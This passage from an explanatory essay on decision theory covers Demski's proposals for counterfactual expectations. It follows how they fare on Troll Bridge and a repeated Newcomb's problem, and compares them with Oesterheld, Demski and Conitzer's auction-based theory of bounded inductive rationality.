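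Another commenter considers an agent that is uncertain about its action only because it explores with a small probability ε. The certificate is for an action that the agent takes only when exploring. If the agent sells the certificate back when it isn't exploring, it gives up a certificate that would have paid nothing, and it may keep the certificate when it does explore. So the agent might not lose every time. Demski accepts that this agent avoids the guaranteed loss, but says causal decision theory still recommends the losing trades to it, which counts against the theory as a source of advice.

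The most important objection is that an agent that knows its own program can often work out what it will do. It then gives every other action probability zero and won't pay anything for certificates on them. The argument still requires the two expectations to agree about the action the agent takes, but someone who takes both boxes can easily accept that. They agree with evidential decision theory that taking both boxes brings $1, and disagree only about what taking one box would have brought.

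Demski concedes that the argument doesn't cover actions with probability zero. He thinks realistic agents are mostly uncertain about what they will do, and that a decision theory should give good advice even to agents that don't follow it. Causal decision theorists rely on the second point when they discuss the Smoking Lesion, since it is hard to see how someone who follows causal or evidential decision theory could face the problem as philosophers describe it.

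So the argument seems fairly strong for an agent that has not yet decided what to do. It is much weaker when the agent has already proved what it will do, which is the case that makes logical counterfactuals hard. Eisenstat had favoured something like the permissive version for some time, but Demski reports that he eventually accepted the argument.

### Agreement everywhere except in the hypothetical

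Even if counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones, an agent that uses only the conditional ones is following the inferential view again, and it refuses to cross the bridge.

Demski's solution is to let the conditional and counterfactual expectations be equal without the agent computing one from the other. He wants them to agree in every situation the agent actually meets, but to be able to differ in a situation that appears only as an assumption in a proof. The agent in the derivation above behaves like this. Under the assumption that PA proves C, its conditional expectation is −10 and its counterfactual expectation is 10. Because of that difference, it would cross, so the assumption is false if PA is sound. In the real situation, both expectations are about 10, so a bookmaker can't exploit the agent.

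The example shows only that the two expectations can be equal, since the agent happened to start with suitable beliefs. Demski therefore wants a restrictive counterfactual decision theory, with enough extra constraints that the two expectations approach each other as the agent learns, at least when it gets good feedback. But the constraints must not make them equal at all times. In particular, a proof that B implies A must not force the agent to accept that A would be true if B were, because the Troll Bridge argument would then work again.

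### Two hypotheses about the boxes

Demski tests whether experience can bring the two expectations together without extra constraints. The agent faces the small Newcomb's problem repeatedly and gets its expectations from a logical inductor whose traders can also bet on counterfactuals. In each round, they can trade one contract on what taking one box would pay and another on what taking both would pay. Let p be the market's probability that the agent takes one box.

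The physical hypothesis treats the contents of the opaque box as independent of the choice, so its expected payoffs are

- one box: 10p
- both boxes: 1 + 10p

On the logical hypothesis, the prediction changes with the choice:

- one box: 10
- both boxes: 1

| Probability of one box | Physical hypothesis: one box / both | Logical hypothesis: one box / both |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0 / 1 | 10 / 1 |
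| one half | 5 / 6 | 10 / 1 |
| near 1 | 10 / 11 | 10 / 1 |

When the market gives one action a probability near 1, the hypotheses agree about that action and differ only about the other one, so the agent can't learn much from the round. When neither action has a probability near 1, the hypotheses disagree about both, and the logical hypothesis is always right about the action the agent takes. Traders who back the physical hypothesis should lose their money in these rounds.

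A trader who backs the logical hypothesis makes no net profit, because both contracts stay in the market after the agent has acted. Suppose that most of the money backs the physical hypothesis and that p is one half. The trader buys the one-box contract at $5 and sells the both-boxes contract at $6. The agent takes one box and finds $10, so the one-box contract rises to $10 and the trader gains $5. But everybody now knows that the opaque box was full, and on the physical hypothesis taking both boxes would have brought $11. The both-boxes contract therefore rises from $6 to $11, and the trader loses $5.

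The trader also breaks even if the agent takes both boxes. The opaque box is then empty, so the one-box contract falls from $5 to nothing and the both-boxes contract falls from $6 to $1. In general, the gain and the loss are both 10(1 − p) when the agent takes one box and 10p when it takes both. Trading only the one-box contract doesn't help either, because the trader gains 10(1 − p) with probability p and loses 10p with probability 1 − p, for an average of zero.

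No later observation can show what the other choice would have paid, so the price can stay at $11 forever. On the physical hypothesis, taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking one. The agent takes one box only as an experiment, and however often it finds $10, it concludes that taking both would have paid $11. It can keep taking both boxes and getting $1 a round when it could have had $10 by taking one.

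Demski looked for a way that traders could profit by betting against the physical hypothesis and didn't find one, but he doesn't claim to have proved that the hypothesis survives. A commenter points out that nothing in principle fixes the price of a contract that no observation will ever settle. If that price stayed where it was, the logical trader would keep its gains on the other contract and eventually win. Demski says he would be glad if this were right, but he expects the richer traders to move the price.

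Eisenstat at one point defended the agent. It only ever takes one box to experiment, so perhaps it believes that the predictor puts $10 in the box to reward experiments and would leave it empty if the agent took one box for the money. No experiment could refute that belief. Demski agrees that learning is impossible in such a world, but he doesn't think this justifies a way of learning that protects the physical hypothesis forever in the ordinary problem.

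### Bets with a refund

The trouble came from the contract on the action that the agent didn't take. If the contracts were ordinary conditional bets, the market would cancel that one. With p at one half, a trader who backed the logical hypothesis would then gain $5 on the contract for whichever action the agent took and get a refund on the other. The trader would profit in every round, prices would move towards $10 and $1, and the agent would learn to take one box.

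However, the prices of a logical inductor's usual conditional bets have to be consistent with what has been proved. To bet on A given B, a trader combines a bet on "A and B" with a second bet that pays the stake back if B is false. Traders can buy and sell the two bets separately. Once the prover has proved that B implies A, a contract on "B and not A" is worthless, and the price of A given B has to be 1. In Troll Bridge, a proof of C makes a contract on "the agent crosses safely" worthless, so the agent expects −10 from crossing and doesn't cross.

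Demski suggests a conditional contract that traders can't take apart. It pays if A and B are both true and refunds the buyer if B is false, but its price wouldn't have to change when somebody proves that B implies A. Suppose a contract on a safe crossing, with a refund if the agent stays, trades at 95 cents. A trader with a proof of C might sell it, expecting the bridge to explode. The market cancels the trade if the agent stays, and the trader loses money if the agent crosses and the bridge holds. So the trader can profit only from explosions that actually happen. Demski admits that this sounds like a hack.

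He doesn't say how the market would keep the price from moving. Under the standard inductor's budget rule, a proof of C would let traders sell the safe-crossing contract without limit, so the new contract seems to need an exemption from that rule. Demski recalls that somebody may have worked out something similar for logical inductors, but he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat couldn't quickly reconstruct it. He suspects that the price in that version followed proofs too.

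The proposal also departs from the standard definition of conditional probability, P(A and B) / P(B). Some philosophers already reject this formula as a definition because it is undefined when P(B) is zero. As far as Demski knows, they still accept its value whenever P(B) is positive. He would let an agent reject the value even then, which he calls a more radical step.

### The chicken rule returns

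Refunds bring back a problem that the permissive version avoided. If the agent is certain it won't take an action, every bet on that action ends in a refund, so the agent learns nothing from the price. Demski therefore thinks this version most likely still needs a chicken rule, although he would be happy to be wrong.

He doesn't think the rule makes the agent fail Troll Bridge again. In the earlier derivation for an agent with probabilities, a proof of C ruled out every reason for crossing except the chicken rule, so PA could conclude that the troll would blow up the bridge. With the new contracts, the agent may also cross because the contract on a safe crossing has a high price. The troll doesn't blow up the bridge when the agent crosses for that reason, so PA can't conclude that the bridge explodes.

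A troll could also punish this reason by blowing up the bridge whenever the contract's price differs from the ordinary conditional probability. Demski sets that case aside as unfair, because no agent could cross safely. But even if the chicken rule is harmless at the bridge, it keeps the agent from proving what it will do, which was Benson-Tilsen's complaint.

### Disregarding a proof

The main objection to both versions, raised earlier, is that the agent disregards a proof it accepts. Demski replied that the agent never encounters such a proof.

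That reply covers only the action the agent takes. A permissive agent without a chicken rule can prove that it won't take the $5 note, and then that taking it would bring 0. It actually finds this proof, and must disregard it to keep valuing the note at 5. This seems harmless, since the proof holds only because the agent leaves the note on the table. But Demski then can't defend the permissive version by saying that its expectations never conflict with any proof in practice.

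A commenter asks which step of the Troll Bridge argument is supposed to be wrong. If we can't find a mistake in it with our best reasoning, an agent that learned to reason as well as we do should presumably accept it too. Demski thinks the agent goes wrong when it moves from "PA refutes crossing safely" to "crossing would not be safe", since the first is only a material implication. The commenter replies that this restates the proposal, because it gives no independent reason to reject the step.

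The same commenter points out that an agent could instead start with the belief that crossing brings −10. It would then stay off the bridge and never see anything to correct that belief. Demski accepts that the wrong distribution of money among the traders can make his agent fail. He says he is only trying to define rationality broadly enough to allow crossing, not to rule such agents out. The agent may still cross to test its belief if it thinks the information is worth the risk, but at this bridge it may well think otherwise.

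This result is weaker than one might have hoped. An agent crosses because it started with a favourable belief or learned one from similar bridges, and an agent with unfavourable beliefs can stay without breaking any rule. But an agent that respects entailment stays regardless of its initial beliefs or what it has seen.

### What Demski left to be worked out

Demski had thought for about a year that counterfactuals were mostly settled apart from the mathematics. When readers took this as a strong claim, he said he should have put it more modestly. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* is largely a list of what somebody would still have to construct or prove.

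The restrictive version had no axioms. Nobody had defined the new conditional contract precisely or shown that it gives the right prices both at the bridge and in the repeated Newcomb's problem. Demski also wanted to prove when the agent's expectations become accurate. The proof would have to assume that the agent gets enough feedback about its payoffs, and either that no action is catastrophic or that the agent doesn't believe any is. For the permissive version, he expected that it would also have to assume that the world contains no problems like Newcomb's.

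Demski also wanted to know when an agent would keep its decision theory if it could rewrite itself or build a successor. He suspected that the permissive version does badly on this test, since an agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem should change itself into one that takes one box. Neither version was meant to handle problems in which an agent has to act on a policy it would have chosen before learning certain facts, which Demski leaves to updateless decision theory.

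Later commenters asked whether anyone had attempted the mathematics. One described their own theory, under which an agent was supposed to cross the bridge and, depending on how one sets up the problem, take one box. They hadn't fully formalized the theory, and it didn't cover learning.

### An agent that tests promises

Demski later worked on a theory that doesn't use counterfactual expectations. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) consider an agent that faces a long series of decisions and gets a reward between 0 and 1 for each. The theory defines a reward only for the option the agent takes.

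They give an example of why this can be sensible. One option always pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and otherwise 0. An agent that takes the first option every time can truthfully say that the second would have paid 1, but it gets 0 if it acts on this. An agent that knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would know which option it was going to take and that the other was better.

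In place of counterfactuals, the agent has a collection of hypotheses, each of which is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent also estimates the reward that it will get. It counts as rational if it meets two conditions in the long run:

- On average, its estimates aren't higher than the rewards that it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent tests it again and again by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

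Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore loses money and can't bid as high. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. These allowances add up to infinity over time, so no hypothesis is shut out forever, but the total paid out per round shrinks toward zero.

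This handles the repeated 5-and-10 problem. Suppose taking the $5 gives a reward of 0.5 and taking the $10 gives a reward of 1, and consider the hypothesis that recommends the $10 and promises a reward of 1. The agent receives the promised reward in every test, so it can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. From some round on, the agent's estimate must therefore be 1. In the long run, its average reward must be at least as high as its average estimate, so it takes the $10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

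Garrabrant's dishonest trader could bet against the $10 without ever having to pay. In the auction, a hypothesis can only oppose an option by recommending a different one and promising more for it, and the agent then finds out whether the promise was true.

The agent also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. With the small payoffs used above, a hypothesis that recommends one box and promises $10 is always right. When the agent tests a hypothesis that recommends both boxes and promises $11, it gets $1. The physical hypothesis survived in Demski's market because it could be wrong about an untaken action without losing money. Here, its claim about taking both boxes counts only when the agent takes them.

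Two such agents can learn to cooperate nearly all the time in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each cares only about its reward in the current round. But they can also learn many other patterns of play. The theory guarantees each agent only the average reward it could secure by itself, which in this game is the payoff for mutual defection.

### Whether this gets an agent across the bridge

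The main text doesn't discuss Troll Bridge, but one can apply the paper's conditions to a bridge that the agent meets repeatedly. Suppose an explosion has a reward of 0, staying 0.5 and a safe crossing 1, and the troll blows up the bridge only if PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, crossing always yields the reward of 1 promised by the hypothesis that recommends it, so the agent learns to cross. A hypothesis that relies on a proof of an explosion can only recommend staying and promise 0.5, so the agent has no reason to prefer it.

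This is encouraging, but it doesn't solve Demski's problem. He wanted an agent that believes what it has proved and still crosses the bridge. The agent in the auction estimates its rewards but doesn't assign probabilities to mathematical statements, so it doesn't respect logic in his sense, and the Troll Bridge argument mostly doesn't apply to it.

The theory also has drawbacks that the 2021 proposal was meant to avoid. The agent has to keep testing any hypothesis that keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, even if it has good reason to fear the recommended action. Demski's objection to forced exploration seems to apply here too. The agent also considers only the reward for the present decision. The theory guarantees good behaviour only in the long run, so it doesn't specify how an agent should act at a bridge it meets once.

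Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether stronger conditions could also give the agent's estimates the coherence of a logical inductor's probabilities. That would bring the theory closer to what Demski wanted. It could also bring back the Troll Bridge problem, if coherence required the estimate for crossing to fall as soon as the agent saw a proof that the bridge would explode.
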